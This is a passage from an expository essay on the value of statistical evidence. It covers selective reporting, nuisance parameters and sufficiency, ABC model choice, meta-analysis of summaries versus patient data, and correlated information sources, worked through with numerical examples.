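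Morris blames most of the 2026 error on the models that pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote. In Morris's own polls that autumn, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points. The projected result was a Democratic lead of about 14 points, but the final published poll had 12. If Morris is right, the individual answers could have given a better estimate than the published figure, which summarised them with a faulty model of the electorate. However, Pew said in its first analysis that it was too early to identify the cause, according to *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), a local news account. Morris also concedes that the test would miss some kinds of non-response, such as Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats and were less willing to take surveys.

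### When an interested party picks the signals

Pollsters usually do not mean to mislead, but some sources do, and they can do it without saying anything false, by choosing which signals to pass on. Suppose the maker of the shop's new product commissions ten surveys, each with an independent normal error of variance 1, and shows the shop only the most favourable result.

The largest of ten such errors is 1.54 on average, and its variance is 0.34. A shop that knows the maker picked the best of ten surveys can subtract 1.54, which leaves an error much smaller than that of a single survey. The selected result is worth 0.345 to this shop, compared with 0.282 for one survey picked at random and 0.380 for the average of all ten.

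A shop that treats the result as a single ordinary survey gains only 0.144. Before the shop sees the result, an outsider can predict that its estimate of the profit will rise by 0.77 on average. If a rival product would earn a guaranteed 0.5 from the same shelf, the shop stocks the new product too often and earns 0.026 less on average than if it had never looked at the result. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the decision maker updates with the correct likelihood.

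The shop can correct the bias only if it knows how the maker chose. If it cannot tell whether there was one survey or a hundred, the right correction might be 0 or 2.51, and the shop again does not know the size of the bias.

Suppose a reporter draws balls with replacement from the urn, in which green balls favour state 1. The reporter wants the listener to believe in state 1, so he shows all the green balls and hides the red. If a listener who knows this also knows that there were three draws, hiding the red balls has no effect, because the listener can work out how many were hidden, and the two counts are sufficient for learning the state. If there were either two draws or ten, with equal probability, then seeing two green balls raises an even prior only to 0.57, compared with 0.69 if the listener knew that there were two draws.

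Suppose instead that the reporter makes three draws and must show exactly one ball. The reporter shows a green one if there is any, so a red ball means that all three were red. Starting from even odds, green raises the probability of state 1 to 0.54 and red lowers it to 0.23. For a ball picked at random, the two posteriors are 0.6 and 0.4. Neither range contains the other, so the Blackwell order does not rank the selected ball against the random one. The random ball is better for guessing the state, giving the right guess 60 per cent of the time against 57.6 per cent for the selected one. But the selected ball is better for someone who will change course only if the probability of state 1 falls below 0.3, because only a selected red ball lowers it that far.

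The same reasoning applies to polls from party-affiliated firms. AAPOR found that Republican-affiliated pollsters were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, and suggested that this may be because they tend to release more Republican-friendly numbers. That would make them more accurate only in years when the average poll leans towards the Democrats. Republican-affiliated firms dominated the polling of some Senate races in late October 2026, but Scher (2026), in *Will Republican Pollsters Try to Skew the Final Averages?*, judged that they had not yet skewed the averages.

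### Can it be rational to decline free evidence?

The credulous shop would have been better off without its evidence because it used the wrong likelihood. Das (2023) argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that even someone who always updates by Bayes' rule can have good reason to refuse free evidence.

Das starts from evidence externalism, the view that what people learn by looking can be a fact about the world, such as that a wall is red, and not merely a fact about how the wall looks to them. Suppose you are about to enter a room. You are 99 per cent sure that its wall is red, and you give 1 per cent to the possibility that the wall is white under a red lamp. If looking can give you the evidence "the wall is red" even when that is false, you will end up certain that the wall is red, whether it is red or white.

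Now suppose you must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and a sure payment of 0.995. Before you look, the bet is worth 0.99 to you, so you prefer the sure payment. After looking, you would take the bet. You can foresee this, and by your current probabilities it would cost you 0.005 on average, so you should choose before you look.

Requiring evidence to be true would solve the problem in this example. You would learn that the wall is red only if it is red. If it were white, you would learn nothing, your probability would stay at 0.99, and looking would do no harm. But the requirement doesn't rule out Das's second example, in which all the evidence is true.

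The wall may be made of sandalwood, and you can smell it as well as look at it. You are 99 per cent confident that the wall is red and made of sandalwood. You see a 0.5 per cent chance that it is white sandalwood under a red lamp, and a 0.5 per cent chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. So you are sure that at most one of your senses is being fooled.

| The wall | Prior | What you learn | Probability of "red and sandalwood" afterwards |
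|---|---|---|---|
| Red and sandalwood | 0.990 | It is red and sandalwood | 1 |
| White sandalwood | 0.005 | It is sandalwood | 0.995 |
| Red ordinary wood | 0.005 | It is red | 0.995 |

Your probability rises from 0.99 in every case. If you could choose between a sure payment of 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and made of sandalwood, you would choose the payment now but the bet after your visit. Again you do better to decide before you go in. Das proves that whenever a way of updating is certain to raise the probability of some proposition, there is a choice like this one in which looking first lowers your expected payoff.

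Good's proof fails at the step where it adds up an action's expected payoffs over all the signals, each weighted by its probability. The sum equals the action's ordinary expected payoff only if exactly one signal arrives in each possible case, and it arrives exactly when it is true. In the sandalwood room, "red", "sandalwood" and "red and sandalwood" have probabilities of 0.995, 0.995 and 0.99, which add up to almost 3 rather than 1. Good's theorem also assumes that people know what their evidence is, but when the wall is white, you learn only "sandalwood" and cannot tell that this is all you have learned.

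Defenders of the theorem can therefore reply that Das has described the evidence wrongly. If your evidence is only that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood, you receive the same signal in all three cases, with the same likelihood in each. Your probability then stays at 0.99, and the visit neither helps nor harms you. Das objects that people can misjudge even their own sensations, as when someone who expects scalding water briefly takes ice-cold water to be hot. Das also objects that if evidence is only ever about appearances, people need some reason, prior to all experience, to believe that things which look red usually are red.

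Another reply keeps the externalist view of evidence but changes the rule for updating. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield proposes that you should update on the fact that you have learned E and nothing stronger, instead of on E itself. Someone who learns only "sandalwood" would then give "red and sandalwood" a probability of zero, since they would have learned more if it were true. The probabilities average to 0.99 again, and free evidence does no harm. Das objects that this rule makes people ignore evidence, because learning that the wall is sandalwood ought to support the claim that it is red and sandalwood. The rule is also hard to follow for someone who cannot tell how much they have learned.

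Das reports that Kevin Dorst denies that the sandalwood case is possible. Dorst accepts a condition from the economist John Geanakoplos, which requires that if two bodies of evidence someone might receive are compatible, one must include everything in the other. "Red" and "sandalwood" are compatible, but neither includes the other. Das answers that sight and smell are separate sources, and that a fault in one need not stop the other from working.

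Ahmed and Salow also discuss evidence that people cannot fully identify. Their example is a clock without markings, on which an observer can place the minute hand only to within a minute. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and so gives a probability of 2/3 to an even number. If it is at 52, the observer thinks an odd number more likely. The observer is sure to be misled about whether the number is odd or even, and can know this in advance. Das agrees with them that there is some truth in the principle that free evidence is worth having, and that the principle holds under ideal conditions.

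Das's examples require people to misidentify their evidence without noticing. A shop that reads a survey result from a page knows which number it has read and can use the likelihood of that number under each state. Good's theorem therefore holds for printed signals and their summaries, provided the shop does not mistake the number on the page for the profit itself.

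## What if something besides the question of interest is also unknown?

A nuisance parameter is an unknown that affects the signals but not the payoffs, such as a survey's bias or the size of the measurement error. The result that a precision-weighted average is sufficient assumes that we know the size of the error. When we don't, an average can lose information even if all the readings are equally precise.

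### Two samples with the same average

Suppose three readings of θ have independent normal errors with the same unknown standard deviation σ. The readings could be 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, or they could be −4, 2 and 8. Both sets average 2, so they would lead to the same posterior for θ if σ were known. When σ is unknown, the spread of the readings is evidence about σ, which determines how far the average is likely to be from θ.

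Leaving out constants, the joint density of n readings is

σ⁻ⁿ · exp{−[D + n(x̄ − θ)²] / 2σ²}

where x̄ is their average and D = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² is the sum of their squared deviations from it. By the factorisation theorem, x̄ and D together are sufficient for the pair (θ, σ). To get a posterior for θ alone we also need a prior for σ. The standard reference prior spreads probability evenly over θ and over the logarithm of σ. Multiplying the density by this prior and integrating over σ gives

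p(θ | x) ∝ [D + n(x̄ − θ)²]^(−n/2).

This curve is centred on the average, and its width is proportional to √D. D is 0.02 for the first set of readings and 72 for the second, so the probability that θ is positive is 0.9996 after the first set and 0.69 after the second. Someone who would win 1 if θ is positive and lose 3 otherwise needs a probability above 0.75, so they should take the bet after the first set and decline it after the second. But both sets average 2, so someone told only the average cannot tell which set they have. With this prior, the average alone does not even give a posterior, because the resulting curve, 1/|x̄ − θ|, has infinite area.

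Suppose three surveys of the shop's product have the same error size σ, which is 0.1 or 6 with equal probability, and the shop's prior for θ is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Whatever σ is, the posterior mean of θ has the same sign as the average of the surveys, so a shop whose alternative earns 0 loses nothing by keeping only the average.

If a rival product would earn 0.5 for certain, the shop needs to know the spread of the survey results, because an average of 2 means an expected profit of 1.99 if σ is 0.1 but only 0.15 if σ is 6. The three surveys are worth about 0.10 to the shop, and their average is worth about 0.06. A shop with only the average has to judge σ from the average itself, so a higher average can lower its expected profit. It expects 0.82 after an average of 2 but only 0.38 after an average of 3, because a result so far from the prior mean suggests that σ is 6.

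### Can a summary be sufficient for θ alone?

A summary that is sufficient for θ and the nuisance parameter λ together is always enough for decisions about θ, but it may contain more than those decisions require. Several statisticians have tried to define a summary that is sufficient for θ alone.

In 1942, Kolmogorov proposed calling T sufficient for θ if the posterior of θ depends on the signals only through T, whatever the joint prior for θ and λ. Hajek's *On Basic Concepts of Statistics* (1965) proves that this definition is "void". Any summary that satisfies it is also sufficient for θ and λ together, so under this definition, caring only about θ never allows a shorter summary.

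To see why, suppose that T is not sufficient for θ and λ together. Then there are two sets of signals, x and x′, that have the same value of T but give different likelihood ratios between two settings of the unknowns, A and B. If A and B have different values of θ, a prior that puts probability one half on each leads to different posteriors for θ after x and after x′. If A and B have the same θ, take a third setting C with a different θ. The ratio of A to B equals the ratio of A to C divided by the ratio of B to C, so at least one of the last two ratios must also differ between x and x′. A prior split evenly between C and the other setting in that ratio then gives different posteriors for θ.

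The two sets of readings with an average of 2 are an example of this. Let A be θ = 2 with σ = 0.1, let B be θ = 2 with σ = 6, and let C be θ = 0 with σ = 6. Suppose someone rules out B and gives A and C equal probability. After readings of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, they should give odds of about 94,000 to 1 that θ is 2. After −4, 2 and 8, they should be practically certain that θ is 0.

That prior ties θ to σ, which few people would do in practice. The definition of Fraser (1956), in *Sufficient Statistics with Nuisance Parameters*, suits people who treat θ and λ as independent. It has two conditions. The distribution of T must depend on θ but not on λ, and once T is known, the distribution of the signals must depend on λ but not on θ. The likelihood then splits in two:

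p(x | θ, λ) = P(T = t | θ) · P(X = x | T = t, λ).

If θ and λ are independent under the prior, averaging over λ makes the second factor the same for every θ, so the posterior of θ depends on the signals only through t.

For example, suppose visitors enter a shop at an unknown rate θ, and each visitor buys something with an unknown probability λ. The number of visitors depends only on θ, and given that number, the number of buyers depends only on λ. Someone who wants to know θ can therefore ignore the number of buyers, unless they believe busy shops attract people who rarely buy. In that case, their prior links θ to λ, and a low share of buyers is evidence of a high rate of visitors.

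In Fraser's own application, the nuisance parameter is a curve. Suppose the readings come from an unknown continuous distribution, and θ is the chance that a reading is above zero. The probability of getting a given number of positive readings depends only on θ, and the sizes of the readings, given their signs, depend only on the shape of the distribution on each side of zero. If we assume nothing about that shape, the count of positive readings is sufficient for θ in Fraser's sense. He uses this to prove that the sign test, which uses only that count, is the most powerful test of its kind for where the readings are centred.

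The average of normal readings doesn't meet Fraser's first condition, because its distribution depends on σ. The average and the spread together don't meet it either, and neither does the full set of readings, even though keeping all the readings loses no information.

Hajek's definition keeps the first condition and relaxes the second. For each θ, there must be some way of averaging over λ that makes T sufficient for θ in the averaged model. Suppose a wind of unknown direction λ pushes a dart off its target by a distance θ, and the dart's landing point is normally distributed around the displaced aim. Let T be the distance from the target to the landing point. The distribution of T depends on θ but not on the wind's direction. Among darts that land at the same distance, the angle clusters around the wind's direction, more tightly for larger θ, so Fraser's second condition fails. But if we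 average over all wind directions equally, every angle is equally probable whatever θ is, so T is sufficient in Hajek's sense.

Hajek proves a guarantee that needs no prior. Suppose the loss from a decision depends on θ but not on λ, and is convex in the action. Then for any rule that uses all the signals, there is a rule that uses only T and whose worst-case expected loss over λ is no larger at every θ. Someone with an opinion about the wind can still do better by also using the angle.

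While the paper was in proof, Hajek noticed that this definition also excluded the average and spread of normal readings as a summary for θ. Under the corrected definition, a summary qualifies for θ if it is sufficient, in the original sense, for θ or for a larger set of unknowns that includes θ. The average and spread together now qualify because they are sufficient for θ and σ, but the average alone still does not.

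Some definitions do accept the average alone. *Partly Sufficient Statistics and Complete Class Theorems for Statistical Decision Problems* (Okuma, 1975) drops Fraser's first condition and keeps the second. It calls a summary "partly sufficient" for θ if, for each fixed value of λ, the remaining detail of the signals has the same distribution for every θ. The average of normal readings meets this condition because, for any given σ, the distribution of the deviations from the average doesn't depend on θ.

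Okuma proves that for each λ and any decision rule, some rule that uses only a partly sufficient summary has the same expected loss. But that rule may be different for each λ, and someone who doesn't know the error size can't tell which one to use. The shop with the rival product had this problem, and for it the average was worth little more than half as much as the surveys.

Okuma's second theorem is for people who have a prior for λ. It also requires that either the distribution of T not depend on λ, or the posterior of λ given T not depend on θ. The average meets neither condition. Its distribution depends on σ, and an average of 2 is much stronger evidence of a large σ if θ is 0 than if θ is 2.

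Another of Okuma's examples has the same weakness. If readings are equally likely to fall anywhere between two unknown limits, the smallest reading is partly sufficient for the lower limit. Yet readings of 3, 3.1 and 3.2 suggest that the lower limit is only just below 3, whereas with readings of 3, 50 and 90 it could be far lower.

Another approach is to remove the nuisance parameter from the model. Basu's *On the Elimination of Nuisance Parameters* (1977) reviews two methods that go back to Fisher and re-examines them from a Bayesian point of view. The marginalising method keeps a summary whose distribution does not depend on the nuisance parameter and ignores the rest of the data. For example, one can keep only D to learn about σ when θ is the nuisance. The conditioning method treats one summary as given and uses the distribution of the remaining data. In the Rasch model, an examiner can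 compare the difficulty of two questions without estimating anyone's ability, by looking only at candidates who solved exactly one of the two.

Marginalising and conditioning can both discard evidence that a Bayesian would use. The shop with only an average learned something about σ from it, which marginalising would discard. Conditioning on the totals makes no use of candidates who solved both questions or neither. But if the examiner already knows that the candidates are able, many scores of zero are evidence that both questions are hard.

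### When the model is unknown

When people are unsure which of several models generated the signals, the model is a nuisance parameter, or part of the state if the decision depends on it. Two models for counts show how much evidence about the model a sufficient summary can lose.

Suppose we count something on several days, such as calls to a helpline. Under a Poisson model, calls arrive independently at a constant average rate. Under a geometric model, a count of y has probability (1 − p)pʸ, which makes both zeros and very large counts more common. Under either model, the total S of n independent counts is sufficient for the unknown rate. But the models disagree about how a given total is likely to be divided between the days. Under the Poisson model each call is equally likely to fall on any of the days, so the probability of the counts y₁, ..., yₙ given their total is

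S! / (nˢ · y₁! · ... · yₙ!).

Under the geometric model, every list of n counts with that total is equally probable. With three days and a total of 6, there are 28 such lists.

| Counts | Probability given the total, Poisson | Probability given the total, geometric | Evidence beyond the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.1235 | 0.0357 | 3.5 to 1 for Poisson |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0357 | 26 to 1 for geometric |

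The total alone also gives some evidence about which model is correct. *Why approximate Bayesian computational (ABC) methods cannot handle model choice problems* (Robert, Marin and Pillai, 2011) gives the Poisson rate an exponential prior with mean 1 and p a uniform prior. With these priors, a total of 6 favours the Poisson model by 1.3 to 1. Multiplying this ratio by those in the table gives odds of 4.6 to 1 for Poisson after (2, 2, 2) and 19.5 to 1 for geometric after (6, 0, 0).

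This matters even to someone who only wants the long-run average number of calls per day. A total of 6 gives an estimate of 1.75 under the Poisson model and 2.33 under the geometric model. If the two models start out equally likely, someone who has seen the daily counts should estimate 1.85 after (2, 2, 2) and 2.30 after (6, 0, 0), but someone who has seen only the total should estimate 2.00 in both cases.

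Collecting more counts doesn't help if we keep only their total. Robert, Marin and Pillai prove that the odds based on the total settle at a fixed number as the number of counts grows, instead of moving towards certainty. If the true average is m, that number is (1 + m)²e⁻ᵐ, or about 1.2 to 1 for m = 2. (The published formula also divides this by m because of an error in one integral, but the conclusion still holds.) Similarly, the average of normal readings can't distinguish between two possible error sizes, since the odds it gives approach 1 to 1 as the number of readings grows. The average and the spread together can distinguish them.

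Biologists often have to choose between models using summaries of their data. The likelihood of genetic data depends on all the family trees that might have produced them and is usually too hard to compute, so many researchers use approximate Bayesian computation instead. A computer picks a model and its parameters at random from the prior, simulates data, and keeps the simulation if its summaries are close to those of the real data. Each model's share of the kept simulations then serves as its posterior probability.

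Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, warn that even with unlimited computing power, the method gives only the probabilities of the models given the summaries, which may be unrelated to their probabilities given the data. When the summary is sufficient under both models, the two sets of odds differ by exactly the ratio in the last column of the table. In general, this ratio can become arbitrarily large or small as data accumulate. People usually can't calculate the ratio for the models that require the method.

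Robert and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by comparing the method with a direct approximation of the likelihood on simulated genetic data. In one experiment, the question was which of two populations a third had branched from. With 24 summaries the two approaches almost always agreed, but with 15 they disagreed in 12 per cent of the data sets. In a more complex experiment, where the third population was either a mixture of the other two or a branch of one of them, they disagreed in 26 per cent. With ten times as many genetic markers and more individuals, the method always chose the right history. Robert and colleagues recommend treating its results as exploratory and simulating data to find out how often it picks the wrong model. The earlier paper by Robert, Marin and Pillai concluded that model comparisons made this way should not be trusted.

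The loss in the Poisson and geometric example is easy to repair. As Robert and colleagues note, Didelot and others had shown that the total and the product y₁! · ... · yₙ! are together sufficient across both models. The product is 8 for (2, 2, 2) and 720 for (6, 0, 0). But Robert and colleagues say this works only in simple cases, because the complex models that people need the method for rarely have a short sufficient summary. *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) points out that the exact posterior probabilities of the models are a sufficient summary for choosing between them, just as the posterior for any unknown state is sufficient for that state. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for the complex models, so the paper approximates them and uses the results as the summaries in a second round of simulation.

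Keeping an extra number can also reveal that none of the models fits. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) discusses five counts with an average of 1 and a variance of 5, such as 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. Under a Poisson model the average and the variance should be about equal. The average alone is consistent with a Poisson rate near 1 and the variance alone with a rate near 5, so only someone who has both can see the conflict.

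### Combining medical studies

Medical researchers who pool several studies, a procedure called meta-analysis, can work from summaries, combining each study's published estimate and standard error, or from full data, requesting every patient's records. Each study has nuisance parameters, such as how well untreated patients do or how strongly age affects the outcome.

Lin and Zeng (2010), in *On the relative efficiency of using summary statistics versus individual-level data*, prove that for all commonly used models, the patients' records add nothing in large samples under three conditions:

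- The effect of interest is the same in every study.
- The nuisance parameters have separate values in each study.
- The studies used maximum likelihood to calculate their estimates.

Their simulations confirmed the result, and they also compared the two methods on data from a genetic association study.

*Combining estimators of a common parameter across samples* (Slud, Vonta and Kagan, 2018) explains the proof. For each possible size of the effect, we find the nuisance value that best fits a study's data and record how good the fit is, which gives one curve per study. If the nuisance parameters are unrelated, we can choose the best value for each study separately, so the combined curve is the sum of the studies' curves. In a large study, the curve is close to a parabola around its peak. The estimate gives the position of the peak and the standard error gives its curvature, so these two numbers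 describe everything that matters about the curve. Averaging the estimates, each weighted by one divided by its variance, then recovers the combined result, just as the precision-weighted average does for the shop's surveys.

If the studies share a nuisance parameter, the combined analysis must use one value of it for all of them. Each separate curve uses its own best value, so the curves no longer add up to the combined one. Requiring a shared value can make the pooled data more informative than the sum of the studies, but never less.

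Suppose one trial gives a drug to 90 patients and a placebo to 10, while another gives the drug to 10 and the placebo to 90. If individual outcomes have variance v, the difference between drug and placebo in each trial has variance v/90 + v/10 = v/9, and the average of the two differences has variance v/18. If placebo patients do equally well on average in both trials, we can instead compare all 100 patients on the drug with all 100 on the placebo, which gives a variance of v/50. The two published differences are only as informative as a pooled comparison of 72 patients, even though the trials included 200.

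But if the placebo patients in one trial were sicker to begin with, pooling would mix the difference between the trials into the estimated effect of the drug. If we don't assume that the placebo groups are alike, the differences within the trials contain all the information about that effect. *A comparison of meta-analysis using literature and using individual patient data*, a talk by Mathew on joint work with Kenneth Nordström, gives the exact condition for the two methods to agree. They always agree if each trial has its own baseline, but if the trials share a baseline, the methods agree only when every trial treats the same fraction of its patients.

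Mathew illustrates the difference with two real meta-analyses in which the trials are assumed to share a baseline. The first analysis in the table compares the logarithms of recovery times after two anaesthetics in nine centres. The second compares the short-term costs of patients treated by counsellors and by general practitioners in four trials.

| Meta-analysis | Estimate from published differences | Estimate from patient data |
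|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetics | 0.627 (standard error 0.099) | 0.679 (standard error 0.098) |
| Counselling costs | 94.1 (standard error 17.5) | 117.1 (standard error 15.9) |

The estimates for counselling costs differ by more than one standard error. Judging by the standard errors, the published differences lose about 17 per cent of the information for counselling costs and less than 2 per cent for the anaesthetics. Mathew's calculation for "patient data" uses only the number of patients, the average and the standard deviation in each group, so a slightly longer summary, with both averages instead of their difference, would have lost nothing under this model.

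Shared nuisance parameters also arise when researchers adjust for a patient characteristic such as age and assume its effect is the same in every trial. The two methods then agree if treatment is related to age in the same way in each trial, but Mathew considers this condition unrealistic.

Slud and colleagues construct examples in which the loss is almost total. Two samples of equal size share an unknown centre β, the parameter of interest. Both come from a skewed version of the normal distribution with the same unknown skewness λ. Errors in the second sample are twice as large, and the analysts must estimate this factor too. The table compares the information about β per observation for different true values of λ.

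| Skewness λ | Separate estimates combined | Pooled data | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0063 | 0.0676 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.0378 | 0.0929 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.1315 | 0.1718 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.3669 | 0.3868 | 95% |

When λ is close to zero, a slight skew is hard to tell from a slight shift. The average of the first sample settles near β + 0.8λ, so that sample alone gives almost no information about β. The average of the second, where the errors are twice as large, settles near β + 1.6λ, so it has the same problem. But twice the first average minus the second is close to β. A researcher with both samples can calculate this, but one with only the two separate estimates of β, each nearly uninformative, cannot. This loss of information depends on the skew. Slud and colleagues show that if the error distribution is symmetric, as in the t distributions, the separate estimates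 lose nothing in large samples, even when the nuisance parameters are shared.

An effect may also vary from study to study. Researchers then often use a random-effects model, which treats the studies' true effects as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its mean. *Relative efficiency of using summary versus individual data in random-effects meta-analysis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves that summaries and patient data are still equivalent in large samples if the studies used maximum likelihood. But summaries can lose appreciable precision when the samples are too small. Data from trials of alcohol interventions confirmed these findings.

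Small samples are also a problem in a lung cancer trial that Slud and colleagues reanalysed. It compared two chemotherapy regimens in 570 patients, whom they grouped into 18 centres, some with only 17 patients. Combining the centres' separate estimates suggests that the experimental regimen prolonged survival by about 19 per cent. A single model for all the patients gives 31 per cent, or 34 per cent if it allows for differences between centres. The standard error of the 34 per cent estimate is almost twice that of the 19 per cent estimate. The comparison shows that researchers can't rely on a large-sample theorem when each summary comes from a few dozen patients, though it can't show that pooling is more accurate, since nobody knows the true effect.

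The estimate and standard error are also not enough when a study tests many effects at once. For example, geneticists test whether any of a set of rare variants is associated with a disease. *Meta analysis of a rare variant association test* (2012) finds that combining only the studies' p-values or test statistics is considerably less efficient than pooling the individual data, while a more sophisticated combination is fully efficient. One reason is that two studies can have equally small p-values whether the same variants stood out in both or different ones did.

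What a study should report therefore depends on what it shares with the others. *Fully Bayesian hierarchical modelling in two stages, with application to meta-analysis* (2013) sets out a method that first analyses each study separately and then combines the results. The second stage can ignore a nuisance parameter that is independent across studies, but must keep any that is not. *Efficient two-step multivariate random effects meta-analysis of individual participant data* (2019) shows that when trials measure patients repeatedly, researchers can also drop each trial's estimates of how outcomes vary within and between patients, because in large samples errors in those estimates are unrelated to errors in the estimated treatment effects. They still need the standard errors of the effects, for the same reason that we needed the spread of the three readings.

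Slud and colleagues advise researchers to report estimates of any nuisance parameters their study might share with others, along with the joint variance matrix of all the estimates, but few do so. Hospitals that plan their analysis jointly can arrange this in advance. *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared medical center data* (2025) proves that centres which share only the results of their own analyses, not their patients' records, lose no information in large samples, even if some parameters differ between centres. Published studies are harder to combine because they may estimate different quantities, for example when one adjusts for age and another for sex. According to *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (2025), the methods that correct for this by using the relationships between the studies' models require individual patients' data.

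## What if the signals share their errors?

The weights that make an average sufficient come from multiplying the signals' densities, which is correct only if the signals are conditionally independent. Many sources don't meet this condition. If the shop's two survey firms buy phone numbers from the same company, and its list contains too many people who love new products, both results will be too high. The covariance of two errors measures how much they move together. When the errors have mean zero, it is the average of their product. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1.

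### Weights for correlated errors

Suppose each signal xᵢ is θ plus a normal error with mean 0, and we know the variances and covariances of all the errors. Arrange them in a square matrix, and let wᵢⱼ be the entries of its inverse. Leaving out constants, the joint density is

exp[−½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − θ)(xⱼ − θ)] = exp[θ Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ − ½θ² Σᵢ wᵢ] · exp[−½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ]

where wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ is the sum of row i. By the factorisation theorem, Σ wᵢxᵢ is sufficient. The sum of the weights is the precision of all the signals together. With independent errors, wᵢ is the precision of signal i, and we are back to the precision-weighted average.

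For two signals with error variances v1 and v2 and covariance c, the weights are proportional to v2 − c and v1 − c. The noisier signal therefore has a negative weight whenever the covariance is larger than the better signal's variance. Suppose the shop's surveys have error variances of 1 and 4 as before, but a covariance of 1.5. The weights are in the ratio 2.5 to −0.5, and the sufficient summary, scaled so that the weights add up to one, is

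1.25x1 − 0.25x2.

If the surveys show profits of 1 and 3, this summary is 0.5, which is lower than both.

The reason lies in the difference x2 − x1, which consists only of error because the state cancels out. On average, the second survey's error is 1.5 times the first's, so when the second result is higher than the first, both are probably too high. The difference has variance 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and its covariance with the first error is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the best guess at the first error is a quarter of the difference. The shop corrects the first result by subtracting this guess, which gives the formula above, x1 − ¼(x2 − x1).

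| Covariance of the errors | Sufficient summary | Value of both surveys | Value of the average with weights 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.71x1 + 0.29x2 | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| 0 | 0.8x1 + 0.2x2 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| 0.5 | 0.875x1 + 0.125x2 | 0.287 | 0.285 |
| 1 | x1 | 0.282 | 0.274 |
| 1.5 | 1.25x1 − 0.25x2 | 0.291 | 0.264 |
| 1.9 | 1.75x1 − 0.75x2 | 0.347 | 0.257 |

With a covariance of 1, the second survey's result is the first's plus independent noise of variance 3, so it adds nothing for a shop that already has the first. Above 1, the value of having both rises again. If the covariance reached its maximum of 2, the second error would be exactly twice the first, and 2x1 − x2 would equal θ.

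By the same reasoning, if a new source's error is b times the existing source's error plus an independent remainder of variance r, the new source adds (1 − b)²/r to the precision. Here b is 1.5 and r is 1.75, so the second survey adds only 1/7 to the first one's precision of 1. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) discusses this question when the sources are experts, using the Mahalanobis distance for intuition. That distance measures how far apart two points are relative to the spread and correlation of the data.

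### The effective number of sources

Now suppose that n sources are equally good, each with error variance v, and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ. By symmetry the weights are equal, so the plain average is sufficient. Its error variance is

v[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of k independent sources would have an error variance of v/k. The n correlated sources are therefore worth exactly as much as

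k = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. This is their effective number. However many sources there are, it cannot exceed 1/ρ if ρ is positive.

| Correlation | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A shared bias of unknown size is a special case of correlated errors. When the random error and the shared bias in the shop's surveys have equal variances, the surveys' total errors have a correlation of 0.5. Any number of these surveys then gives the shop no more information than two surveys with independent errors of the same total variance.

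If each survey's total error has variance 1 and the correlation is 0.5, one survey is worth 0.282 to the shop, two are worth 0.302 and ten are worth 0.320. Two independent surveys would be worth more, at 0.326. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that for normal errors in general, the upper bounds on precision tend to be remarkably low and the value of each additional source can fall rapidly. Even with many sources, the total value can stay well below that of perfect information. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* therefore recommends training experts so that their opinions are relatively independent, or combining the opinions with a method that accounts for their dependence.

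Correlation can also help, as the bottom rows of the first table show. Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, point out that an extra assumption in Clemen and Winkler's model rules out some of these effects. They study two experts and two states, keeping each expert's reliability fixed and changing only how their signals are related. Suppose each expert is right 80 per cent of the time, the states are equally likely, and acting gains 7 in state 1 and loses 3 in state 0.

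| The experts' errors | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Probability that they are right if they agree | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Are independent | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Never coincide | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

The experts in the last row disagree more often, but they are always right when they agree. Cheng and Börgers prove that for every conditionally independent pair, some pair of this kind disagrees more and ranks higher in the Blackwell order. So an independent second opinion is not always the best one.

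### When nobody knows the correlation

A summary with negative weights is risky if the assumed covariance is wrong. If the shop used 1.25x1 − 0.25x2 and the errors were independent, the summary would be worth 0.238, less than the first survey alone. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* likewise finds, for normal errors, that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

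*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) studies how to decide when you know how reliable each source is but not how the sources are related. The goal is the strategy with the best guarantee, meaning the highest expected payoff under the least favourable correlation. In the paper's example, a health agency writes a guideline for patients who are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treating a Covid patient is worth 30, treating a flu patient is worth −20, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. One study has found that 90 per cent of Covid patients and 50 per cent of flu patients cough. Another has found that 50 per cent of Covid patients and 90 per cent of flu patients have a fever. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

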